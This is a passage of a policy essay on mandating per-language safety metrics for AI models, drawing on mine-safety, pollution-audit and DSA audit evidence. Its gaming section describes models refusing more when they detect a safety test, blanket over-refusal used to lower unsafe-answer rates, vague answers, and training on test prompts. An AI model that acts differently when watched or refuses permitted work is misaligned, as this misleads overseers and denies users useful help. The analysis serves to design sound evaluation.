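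Many of the readers are now machines. Investment firms use software that scores a filing's tone by counting negative words or, more recently, by running a language model over it. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that companies whose filings were often downloaded by machines avoided words that the software scored as negative more than they avoided words that were negative only in dictionaries made for human readers. The shift followed the 2011 publication of Loughran and McDonald's word list for financial documents, which is good evidence that companies were writing for the software. According to Cao's summary, the published version of the study found a stronger effect in companies that needed to raise money and in those with less to fear from lawsuits.

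Developers could write system cards the same way. If a bank asks a language model to compare ten cards, the model might give a rosier summary of a card that describes a 15% unsafe-response rate in Swahili as "an area of continued progress". The wording matters much less if a mandate requires developers to put the rates in fixed fields of a machine-readable file.

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

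In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That summer Congress added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section requires companies that file with the SEC to include their American mines' safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. The SEC's detailed rule, *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), covers specified violations, related penalties and legal actions, and deaths. A company must also file a separate report, called an 8-K, whenever inspectors issue an "imminent danger order" at one of its mines.

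This information was already public, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had been publishing its inspection results online since 2000. The law is unusually useful for research because it changed where people could find the records without changing what was in them.

In a 2017 paper, the accounting researchers Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett studied the effects by comparing mines whose owners file with the SEC (151 companies) with mines whose owners don't. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that the law reduced citations for safety violations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity fell by 0.9%.

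The comparison group matters because safety could have improved everywhere after the disaster. Suppose that injuries fell from 100 to 75 at the mines the law covered and from 100 to 86 at the others. The researchers would credit the law only with the difference between 86 and 75, a reduction of about 13%, and not with the whole fall of 25%. (These numbers are invented to give the right result.)

The drop in citations makes the drop in injuries more credible. Mine operators report injuries themselves, so a company could have lowered that figure by not reporting minor accidents. Government inspectors write the citations, and the researchers measured citations per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections wouldn't explain the drop. Productivity also fell, which fits a real change because working more safely usually takes more time.

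Christensen and colleagues think the filings worked by making investors more aware of safety. They found that when a company reported an imminent danger order in an 8-K, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing reacted especially strongly. The typical fall in the share price was also 1.4 percentage points larger, which would cost shareholders of a $1 billion company an extra $14 million. The researchers call SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community". Investors may not have known about the agency's website, or may have found its data hard to use.

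This explanation is uncertain. *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets* (2020), a small case study, found no share-price reaction to mine-safety disclosures, although its results were preliminary. Executives may also have acted because they now saw the safety record, along with the accounts, before each filing, which would not have depended on investors. And Massey Energy, the owner of Upper Big Branch, was a listed company, so the explosion there may have frightened managers of other listed companies more than it frightened private owners. The comparison would then attribute some of the explosion's effect to the law.

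Campaign groups don't seem to have been part of the mechanism. In a master's thesis, *Does mandatory ESG disclosure play a role in NGOs' decisions*, Voh matched 1,125 mines covered by the law with 1,125 similar mines that weren't, and found that campaign groups didn't target the covered mines any more often. The groups could already get fresher data from the agency's website. However, Voh treated the disclosures as starting in January 2012, when the SEC's detailed rule took effect. Companies had been required to disclose since August 2010, according to the National Law Review, so much of the "before" period came after the change, which would make an effect harder to detect.

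Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, objects that the law exempts mining companies that don't file with the SEC, whose workers face the same dangers. She also thinks it stretches the legal idea that companies should disclose what matters to investors. Companies object that they must report violations even if the agency later reduces or cancels them, as it often does. That seems unfair to an individual company, but letting companies leave out disputed violations would be worse, because they would have reason to dispute all of them. An AI developer could likewise dispute every answer that graders marked as unsafe.

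Glaeser and Guay (2017), in *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, ask how far the finding extends to other information in SEC filings. For AI, it probably applies more to where the figure is published than to the use of securities law. Investors care about an imminent danger order because it can stop a mine from earning money. A high unsafe-response rate in Telugu would cost Google so little revenue that its shareholders would have no reason to sell, even if the figure appeared on the first page of its annual report. Business buyers are more likely to care, but many choose a model from a cloud company's online catalogue, where they see its price and speed. A regulator could require the unsafe-response rates by language to appear there as well as in the system card.

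### Who would read a safety figure for Telugu or Swahili

There is little public evidence on who reads system cards or whether buyers use them. If large customers had relied on Anthropic's language tables, the company would have had a good reason to keep them, so their disappearance suggests that few did. This is weak evidence, because large customers can ask for unpublished figures under a confidentiality agreement. Smaller ones usually can't, so a public table would help them most. A regulator could measure readership by hosting the files itself and publishing the request logs, as the SEC did with EDGAR.

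Governments may be the most powerful potential readers. Telugu is the main language of the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Telangana and has more than 80 million speakers. If either state bought a chatbot to advise farmers, its officials could reject any model whose unsafe-response rate in Telugu was above, say, 5%, or withhold payment until the developer lowered the rate. They could also ask how often the model answers Telugu questions in English.

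A single contract can pay for a repair. Suppose fixing a model's refusals in Telugu costs $200,000 and the state's contract would bring the developer $2 million in profit. The repair pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points ($200,000 ÷ $2 million). But the safety metric would have little influence if every bidder were equally bad or if officials chose on price alone.

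A Kenyan bank could use the Swahili figure in the same way, but this might benefit only its customers. In the stock market, the dentist benefits from the fund manager's reading because both pay the same price. AI has no such shared price, so a developer could give the bank a special Swahili filter and leave its free chatbot unchanged. A mother in Mombasa who asked that chatbot about her child's fever would be no safer. Retraining the underlying model would help her, but the bank has no particular reason to demand it. A government could require that any safety repair it pays for also go into the public version.

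Insurers could in principle charge a hospital more to cover a chatbot with a bad safety record in Telugu. To set the price, they would need to know what claims unsafe answers lead to, and a new kind of product has little claims history. They would also need a separate rate of unsafe answers to ordinary medical questions, which the overall rate doesn't cover.

Journalists and researchers can't withhold a contract, but they can inform the public. A Telugu newspaper could explain the Telugu results in an English system card to its readers, much as the Dutch press reported that X had only one Dutch-speaking moderator. Researchers could test the same model with their own Telugu prompts and report whether their results were close to the developer's. Their reports would especially help a state government that has no staff who can judge a safety test.

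Smaller languages may have no such readers. Under a mandate, a developer could publish a figure for Quechua that no large buyer needs and no newsroom has time to examine. The regulator could give each of these languages at least one expert reader by paying a university group to read the figures every year, question the developer about bad ones, and explain the results to local health workers and radio stations. That would cost far less than the tests.

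## How a developer could improve the score without improving safety

Suppose a model's published unsafe-response rate in Quechua falls from 8% to 4% in a year. The model may be safer, or the developer may have gamed the metric, which means changing something that improves the published figure without making the model safer for its users.

A developer games the score if it tries four AI judges and keeps the one that flags the fewest answers. If its judge misses half of the unsafe Quechua answers and nobody has noticed, the score is wrong because of an honest error. Real but narrow improvements aren't gaming either. Chilean cereal producers who stopped just below the sugar limit still removed some sugar, and a developer that fixes only the kinds of fraud in the test still makes its users a little safer.

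Outsiders can rarely see what a developer intended, but they can give the model new harmful prompts of the same kind, along with some harmless ones. If it handles the harmful prompts better than before and the harmless ones no worse, the improvement is probably real.

### Refusing more requests

The easiest way to reduce unsafe answers is to make the model refuse more requests of every kind. Suppose a model answers 8% of harmful requests unsafely and refuses 3% of harmless ones. If its developer makes it refuse a random half of all requests, the rate of unsafe answers falls to 4%, but the model now refuses 51.5% of harmless requests (3 + 97 ÷ 2).

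| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-response rate | 8% | 4% |
| Over-refusal rate | 3% | 51.5% |
| Share of harmful requests refused minus share of harmless requests refused | 89 points | 44.5 points |

The last row assumes that the model either refuses a harmful request or answers it unsafely. The model's unsafe-response rate has halved, even though the model has become half as good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

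A developer could improve its score by making a filter stricter in one language only. Like refusing at random, though to a lesser degree, this tends to block safe requests along with harmful ones. *PowerBench* (2026), which summarises two standard tests of over-refusal, notes that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more safe ones too.

A model can also get a low unsafe-response rate by not understanding the question, as Aya 101 did in Yoruba. In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 27 models built for particular countries. They wrote harmful requests based on local life, such as one about a fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many South Korean tenants pay instead of rent. They disguised these requests to get past safeguards, and an AI judge sorted the replies into unsafe answers, proper refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent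 text.

Seven of the local models gave unsafe answers less than 35% of the time. Four of the seven gave more irrelevant replies than proper refusals. The table shows those four and, for comparison, Sarvam-105B.

| Model | Country | Unsafe | Irrelevant or incoherent | Properly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6% | 54.4% | 28.0% |
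| Kumru-2B | Türkiye | 17.6% | 44.7% | 37.7% |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% |
| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% |

Param2 had a lower unsafe-response rate than Sarvam-105B, but it properly refused only 3.1% of the requests. A later version that understood Hindi better might answer many of the rest. A Hindi speaker who saw only the unsafe-response rates would conclude that Param2 was the safer model.

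These developers probably weren't trying to game a score, since no law required them to publish one. Under a mandate, though, a developer in this position would have a reason not to improve its model's Hindi. The ten leading international models in the study almost never gave irrelevant replies, so the problem mostly concerns smaller developers. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with people on 82.9% of the answers they checked.

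The over-refusal and acceptability rates in the mandate outlined earlier would expose both problems. Besides extra grading, measuring them requires harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and good ones are hard to write. One English test includes the question of how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a computer program, and the double meaning may be lost in a Thai translation. Most of the tools are also made for English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that a standard program for detecting refusals worked only in English, so the researchers had to compile French and German word lists from the models' own refusals.

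### Answers that are safe but less useful

An over-refusal rate doesn't count answers to harmless questions that leave out the useful part. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured this loss of helpfulness in four open models. They compared each model with a copy altered to remove its tendency to refuse, using harmless requests that sounded dangerous, in English and five other languages. An AI judge picked the more helpful answer. The more often it picked the altered copy's answer, the more helpfulness users had lost to safety training.

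The altered copy of Google's Gemma 3 had a win rate that was, on average, 19.3 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English. The difference was 10.9 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and only 0.6 for Meta's Llama 3.3. For Qwen3, also from Alibaba, the win rate was 10.3 points higher in English. The paper concludes that users of other languages consistently give up more for safety than English users do, but its results clearly show this for only two of the four models.

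Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to the model's safeguards failing to engage outside English. That explanation looks weak, because Qwen3's unsafe-response rate was 6.7% in English and between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages.

The results for Gemma 3 are more worrying. On the hardest set of 100 harmless prompts, it refused 22 in English and 53 in Vietnamese. Its unsafe-response rate was also higher in Vietnamese (8.3%) than in English (5.4%), though that difference could be due to chance. On the two easier sets, refusals explained much less of the loss. When both versions answered, the altered copy usually won because its answer was more practical or complete.

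A developer could keep a model's unsafe-response and over-refusal rates low by training it to give vague answers. Graders could catch this by scoring how helpful its answers to harmless prompts are, but helpfulness is harder to judge than refusal. In the study, the AI judge and native speakers gave the same verdict about 77% of the time, though they seldom preferred opposite answers. The full comparison also requires a copy of the model without its safeguards, which outsiders can't make for a closed model such as Claude. A regulator would probably do better to start with the over-refusal rate and spot-check answers for vagueness.

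### Behaving better during the test

A model may also be more careful when it can tell that someone is testing it. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, 2026) gave four open models the same requests with and without a note saying that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. With the note, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 14.4 percentage points in five Indian languages and by 10.6 points in English. The refusal rate for harmless requests in the Indian languages also rose, from 6.9% to 11.3%.

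With the note, the models refused harmful requests as often in the Indian languages as in English, so a test that a model recognises could hide a gap between languages. A subtler hint also had an effect: the models refused more harmful requests with a note that a safety team would review the conversation than with a note that the company logged conversations to improve its service.

Testers don't usually tell a model that it is being tested, but a stiffly translated prompt about bomb-making doesn't look much like an ordinary message, and a developer could train its model to be especially careful with prompts of that kind. The study covered only mid-sized models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, and its grading was less reliable in Telugu.

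Native speakers could write test prompts that read like real messages, though this would take more of their time. A regulator could also have each test run twice, once with a note announcing it. If the model refused much more often with the note, that would suggest it behaves differently when it detects a test. If refusals stayed the same, the regulator would learn less, since the model might have detected the test even without the note.

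### Publishing the best of many tries

A developer usually produces several versions of a model before choosing one to release. If it tests them all and publishes only the best score, part of that score is luck.

Withholding weaker scores became a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Developers like to advertise the ranking these votes produce. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had privately tested many versions there and could withhold the weaker scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4 and, according to the paper, then made one model public, which ranked second.

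The researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects much of this. LMArena wrote that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter several versions. It attributed the difference between the two identical copies to ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. It estimated that a developer testing 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would fade as new votes came in.

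The point about noise doesn't answer the criticism, because picking the best of several noisy scores favors lucky ones. But LMArena is right that new votes remove that luck over time. The operator, now called Arena, still allows private testing of several versions of a model. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it labels the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.

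A safety table gets no new votes that could correct a lucky figure, so the figure would stay there until the next model. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true unsafe-response rate of 5% in Quechua, and tests each one on 140 prompts. If luck affects each result independently, there is about an 80% chance that at least one version gives three or fewer unsafe answers, a rate of 2.1% or lower. A larger test would reduce the problem but not remove it. With 2,200 prompts, the best of the 20 would typically score about 4.1%.

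Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. A safety law shouldn't limit private testing, because developers find faults by testing drafts. The law could instead let them test drafts freely on practice prompts, then require an official test of the exact model they intend to release. If a developer repaired the model and took the official test again, it would have to publish both results. An unlucky developer's first score would be somewhat unfair and would stay public, though readers could see from the margin of error how much luck could matter.

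### Training on the test

A developer that trains a model on the test prompts can get an excellent score that is weak evidence of how safely the model handles other requests. The developer may do this by accident, because public tests end up on web pages used as training data.

Many multilingual safety tests are translations of English ones, so they may not be new to a model that has seen the originals. Suppose a model has learned from the web to refuse a particular English request for help with tax fraud. It may also refuse the Swahili translation, even if it has never seen that sentence, because it stores some of the meaning in a form that its languages share. But a Swahili speaker who asks about a different fraud, in words that no test-writer used, may still get help.

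Yao, Zhuang and colleagues demonstrated this kind of leak in the opposite direction in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024). They trained two small open models on translations of standard exam questions and tested the models on the English originals. After training on the Spanish versions, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 64% to 81% in general knowledge and from 42% to 94% in mathematics. Three methods for detecting leaked questions missed almost every case. On a third exam, scores sometimes fell, possibly because the translations were poor.

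Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) got a similar result with Arabic in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*. All four of their models improved on an English knowledge exam, and detection methods that looked for the English text mostly failed. They also cite earlier work showing that models can recall memorised English material in other languages, including lower-resource ones. Transfer in that direction, from English to another language, is what matters for a Swahili safety test.

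These experiments used exams and did not measure whether refusals leak in the same way. Some related evidence comes from safety filters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that they did much worse on new prompts than on public ones, which suggests that some had been trained on the public ones.

Leakage could also distort comparisons between languages. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, leakage was generally stronger between English and other European languages than between English and Chinese, Japanese or Korean. If the same is true of safety tests, a leaked test would inflate a model's score more in French than in Korean.

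The remedy is to keep the prompts secret and replace them regularly. *AILuminate* (2025) describes how the MLCommons consortium does this. The consortium uses 12,000 confidential prompts for official grading. It has another 12,000 for practice and publishes a tenth of those. It also keeps prompts in reserve to swap into the official test. If a model does much better on the old prompts than on equally hard new ones, it has probably learned the old ones.

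Keeping the test prompts secret prevents outsiders from spotting bad translations. Because researchers could read MultiJail's prompts, they found a request to hot-wire a car that had been mistranslated as a request to warm it. Developers also see any prompt that a tester sends to a model on their servers, so a prompt may stay secret only until its first use. A developer that runs the test itself needs the prompts beforehand, so someone else would have to hold them and run the official test.

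Replacing a quarter of the 220,000 prompts in 100 languages each year would cost about $175,000 to $500,000 at the rates used earlier, and all the developers could share that cost. New prompts make it harder to compare scores from one year to the next, so the regulator would have to keep some of the old ones.

### Narrowing what the developer has to report

A developer can also improve its table by leaving out the worst results, for instance by dropping a weak language from its list of supported languages. The model could still answer in that language. In the main tests by Yoon and colleagues, Llama 3.3 answered in all five non-English languages, although Meta officially supports only one of them, Thai.

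Basing the reporting requirement on actual use, with the yearly draw by lot for little-used languages, would close this loophole. The developer would have to identify the languages used in a sample of conversations, as Anthropic has done for its own research. This raises privacy concerns, though the regulator would need only the totals. Some short messages would also be assigned to the wrong language.

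The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to two of 50 standard prompts in Hindi (4%) and five of 25 Hindi prompts with added context (20%). With so few prompts, the true difference could be much smaller. Still, a developer free to choose the test would have reason to pick the standard prompts.

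A developer could also improve the score by leaving out awkward prompts. Choi and colleagues had to exclude 100 of CroissantLLM's 450 prompts, nearly all because they were too long for the model to process, so its unsafe-response rate of 8.0% covers only the other 350. If all the excluded prompts had produced unsafe answers, the rate would have been about 28%. The researchers reported the exclusions and checked that they didn't change the main finding, but a developer might mention similar exclusions only in a footnote, or not at all.

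A regulator could prevent most of this by fixing the prompts, the AI judge, the judge's instructions and the treatment of missing answers, so that every developer takes the same test. But a fixed test can become too easy, as Anthropic's did, and a regulator may take years to replace it. A single judge would also make the same mistakes with every developer's models, and developers would learn which unsafe answers it marks as safe. The regulator would need the power to change the test every year without a new law.

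### Is a figure that developers can game better than none?

Even a poor figure arguably gives journalists and researchers something to check. If a developer publishes 4% for Quechua, a university can test that claim with its own prompts and expose it if it's false, which it couldn't do if the developer published nothing. Repairs like the one by Aziz and colleagues also look cheap, so some developers might find it easier to fix the model than to disguise the problem.

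Publishing an unsafe-response rate alone could easily do more harm than publishing nothing. If the law required only that rate, a developer could lower it by making its model refuse more requests in Quechua, and Quechua speakers could lose useful answers because of a law meant to protect them. A bank comparing two models would also prefer one whose developer had gamed the metric to reach 4% over one with a rate of 8% that hadn't been gamed.

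Reporting the over-refusal rate beside the unsafe-response rate makes the table much harder to fake, especially when the unsafe-response rate is high. A model that refused requests at random would have to refuse 87.5% of them to cut its unsafe-response rate from 40% to 5%, and its over-refusal rate would rise from 3% to about 88%. Picking the luckiest of 20 versions wouldn't help much either, since it usually lowers the unsafe-response rate by only a few points.

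A developer could hide a large safety gap between languages by training on the test or choosing an easy one. A common test with secret prompts therefore matters more than rules about private versions or vague answers. If a legislature can't pay for such a test in 100 languages, it would do better to start with 20 than to let developers write their own tests for all 100.

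## Who checks the figures, and who pays them

A developer that grades its own safety test has a reason to be generous. A law could require someone else to check the results, but firms usually choose and pay their own checkers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no market where anyone but the audited firm hired the auditor. They tested an alternative on factories in Gujarat, a state in western India.

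### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires a private auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. On paper, an auditor can't work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose its licence for filing a false report.

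Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the usual system. For the others, the researchers and the pollution board changed four things:

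- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

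Near the end of the second year, the researchers rechecked plants in both groups. The second and third rows of the table show how many readings for particulate matter, an air pollutant, fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
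| Re-check readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, while the re-checks found that 59% broke it. The reform removed most of the false reporting, but not all of it. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants under the reform, so the reform changed how firms behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

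Pollution also fell at the reformed plants. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and limiting the influence of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The improvement was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

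The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings just above the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. A disclosure mandate with no minimum score would carry no such penalty for a bad result. The experiment therefore supports the claim that independent checks would make safety figures accurate more strongly than the claim that accurate figures would make models safer.

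The researchers tested the four changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each change separately. The changes also seem to depend on each other. An auditor who faced no re-checks could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't assigned to plants. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. But the researchers didn't randomise that timing, so something else may have caused the jump. A legislature that copied only the central fund couldn't count on the same results.

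Doing the same kind of re-check for AI would be fairly cheap. Suppose a regulator picks 20 of 100 languages at random, runs 140 prompts in each, and pays two people to grade every answer. That makes 5,600 judgements, or about 190 hours of work at two minutes each. At the $19 to $54 an hour used earlier, grading would cost about $3,500 to $10,000 per model. If a developer had published an unsafe-answer rate of 5% for a language where the true rate was 15%, the graders would find about 21 unsafe answers instead of the expected seven. If a developer had falsified its figures in five languages, the regulator would have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of them.

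Paying for accuracy would be harder to copy. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so their readings were a good standard for accuracy. Another grader's opinion of an Amharic answer is a weaker standard, and a bonus for matching it would encourage graders to guess what others will say. A regulator could instead mix in some answers whose grades several experts had already agreed on, and pay the bonus for grading those correctly.

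### Platforms choose their own auditors

Besides requiring moderation figures by language, the DSA makes very large platforms undergo an independent audit at least once a year. As in Gujarat, the company being audited hires and pays the auditor. The law rules out some obvious conflicts of interest. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months.

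The first round of DSA audits covered 19 services. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* Many of the audit firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. By 2025 the audit requirement applied to 25 services, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2025).

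Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined all 19 first-round reports. Only Wikipedia met every obligation that applied to it. Auditors also gave a separate verdict on Article 42(2), the rule on figures by language. Nine services complied fully, five complied partly and two failed. LinkedIn's auditor couldn't reach a conclusion, and the rule didn't apply to the two search engines. These are the verdicts for the eight social media platforms:

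| Platform | Auditor | First-round verdict on Article 42(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | Partly compliant |
| Instagram | EY | Partly compliant |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | No conclusion |
| Pinterest | EY | Compliant |
| Snapchat | EY | Partly compliant |
| TikTok | KPMG | Compliant |
| X | FTI Consulting | Not compliant |
| YouTube | EY | Partly compliant |

TikTok's pass is surprising, because in late 2023 it gave accuracy figures by country instead of by language.

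An auditor can give a verdict on Article 42(2) without checking whether the figures are right. Zornetta found that auditors typically read the platform's documents, interviewed staff and compared samples from the published report with internal records. This can expose serious errors. When Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the online fashion shop's internal data, it got different numbers from the ones Zalando had published. But comparing a report with internal records won't reveal errors in the records themselves, which can occur when nobody who reads a language reviews the software's decisions in that language.

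### X replaces its auditor

The two firms that audited X treated the same rule differently. FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) found that X published the number of moderators for each language but didn't break down its accuracy figures by language, and recommended that it do so. FTI's overall opinion of X was negative, but under EU rules a single failed obligation is enough for a negative opinion.

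FTI also criticised how X assessed the risks its service poses to society. X declined to act on those recommendations, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating the same obligations and might reach a different view. X hired the accounting firm BDO for the second round, published in November 2025. Albert found that, of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and the online marketplace AliExpress had changed auditors.

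Changing auditors is legal, and some EU rules for other kinds of audit require it from time to time. X may have had other reasons for the switch. But other auditors could see that the firm hardest on its client had lost the work.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave X a positive verdict on Article 42(2), concluding that X had published accuracy figures for every official EU language. BDO lists five steps behind that verdict. It asked X in one and looked at X's public reports in the other four. Yet X's next report, for the second half of 2025, covered only seven of the 24 languages. Either X had dropped most of them within months, or BDO had accepted an incomplete table.

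None of the five steps tested whether the accuracy figures were correct. FTI had noticed that figures by language were missing, and BDO later checked that they were included, but neither audit report shows that anyone sampled posts in, say, Polish and measured how often X's software was right.

BDO's report also contains at least one careless verdict. BDO rated X "Positive" on the clarity of its terms and conditions but said in the same sentence that X had "partially complied".

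FTI could be lenient too. It passed X on the duty to give researchers access to public data, although the Commission had already accused X of breaking that rule. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA's transparency rules.

### What the auditors refused to judge

BDO withheld judgement on ten obligations because the Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. BDO's overall opinion was negative only for that reason, and would otherwise have been "Positive with comments". EY had similarly skipped 14 obligations in its first audit of Facebook. The European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases.

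The auditors argue that the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also worry about being sued if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the law that allows auditors to skip these obligations, and points out that FTI assessed compliance with them anyway. Holznagel has the better case. An investigation suggests that something may be wrong, which makes an independent check more useful. An auditor could also state that its conclusion rests only on the evidence it has seen.

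Two other limits matter more for figures by language. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law, so it judged Facebook largely by the law's wording and, where they existed, by Facebook's own definitions. For example, Facebook had defined "timely" handling of a complaint as within 72 hours. An auditor of AI models working on these terms might accept a developer's own definition of an unsafe answer, which would leave the most important choice in the test unchecked.

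EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated in several audits that they gave no assurance on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or worked. An accuracy figure for automated moderation describes how an algorithm works. An auditor could still check the arithmetic behind the figure, but a firm that gives no assurance on the algorithm is unlikely to find out whether it misclassifies Greek content.

A law that required audits of per-language safety metrics should list the tests the auditor has to run. Otherwise the auditor might confirm only that a table has a row for Telugu, without reading any of the model's answers in Telugu.

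### Outside testing of AI models

Developers of the most advanced AI models who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. The Code focuses on catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't normally lead to a test of medical advice in Amharic.

A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looks for qualified evaluators early enough and fails to find any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a reasonable search. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

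The second exemption would be a serious loophole in a law on per-language metrics. A developer could spend a month advertising for Khmer speakers with medical training, get no replies and release the model without a check. Languages with the fewest experts would therefore be checked least. A regulator that kept its own list of evaluators could close much of this loophole, because the search would no longer be left to the developer.

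AI companies have gone further in recent proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside the leading companies. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Both proposals are mainly about the dangers of much more powerful models, so a government could adopt either without anyone checking what a chatbot tells Telugu speakers about medicines. But if a law gave evaluators the right to test models before release, adding languages to their work would be much easier than creating a separate system.

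### What it takes to check a small language

If two people each graded 2,200 answers at two minutes per answer, each would need about 73 hours, or roughly two working weeks. That is manageable, but finding two suitable people is harder. Even Telugu had only one grader in the joint government test.

Grading many answers also requires knowledge of the subject. A grader judging Amharic advice on a child's dose of painkiller has to read Amharic and know the correct dose. Ordinary native speakers could grade most answers and pass the medical ones to an Amharic-speaking nurse or pharmacist. Translating the answers for a doctor abroad would be a poor substitute, because the translation might correct a mistake or introduce one.

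In a small language, the developer may already have hired the few qualified people to write training data or grade its own tests. If they also checked the developer's safety figures, they would be reviewing their own work or that of a client they hope to work for again. The DSA's 12-month rule would exclude them, but applying it strictly might leave nobody to do the job. The regulator could let these people write prompts and check translations, while finding graders who have no recent ties to the developer.

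Graders also need decent pay. In Gujarat the usual fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples, so auditors often skipped them. An underpaid grader would be similarly tempted to skip the work, since it takes seconds to ask an AI judge for a verdict and sign it. The regulator could catch some of this by including answers that AI judges are known to get wrong, such as those that open with a warning and then give harmful help.

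Evaluators should test the product that people use, including its filters and standing instructions, through ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise. Gujarat's plants knew the dates of their audits, though not of the re-checks, so they could have run their pollution controls harder on audit days. A developer that knew which accounts belonged to evaluators could likewise give them a more cautious version of the model. A second test through the API would show what business customers get.

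Evaluators who use ordinary accounts need legal protection. They have to send hundreds of harmful requests, which could break the developer's terms of use or get their accounts suspended. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test models and publish their findings, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A law should extend this protection to people who check per-language metrics. It should also protect them from prosecution in their own countries, since typing a request for bomb-making instructions could attract police attention.

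### Who should do the checking

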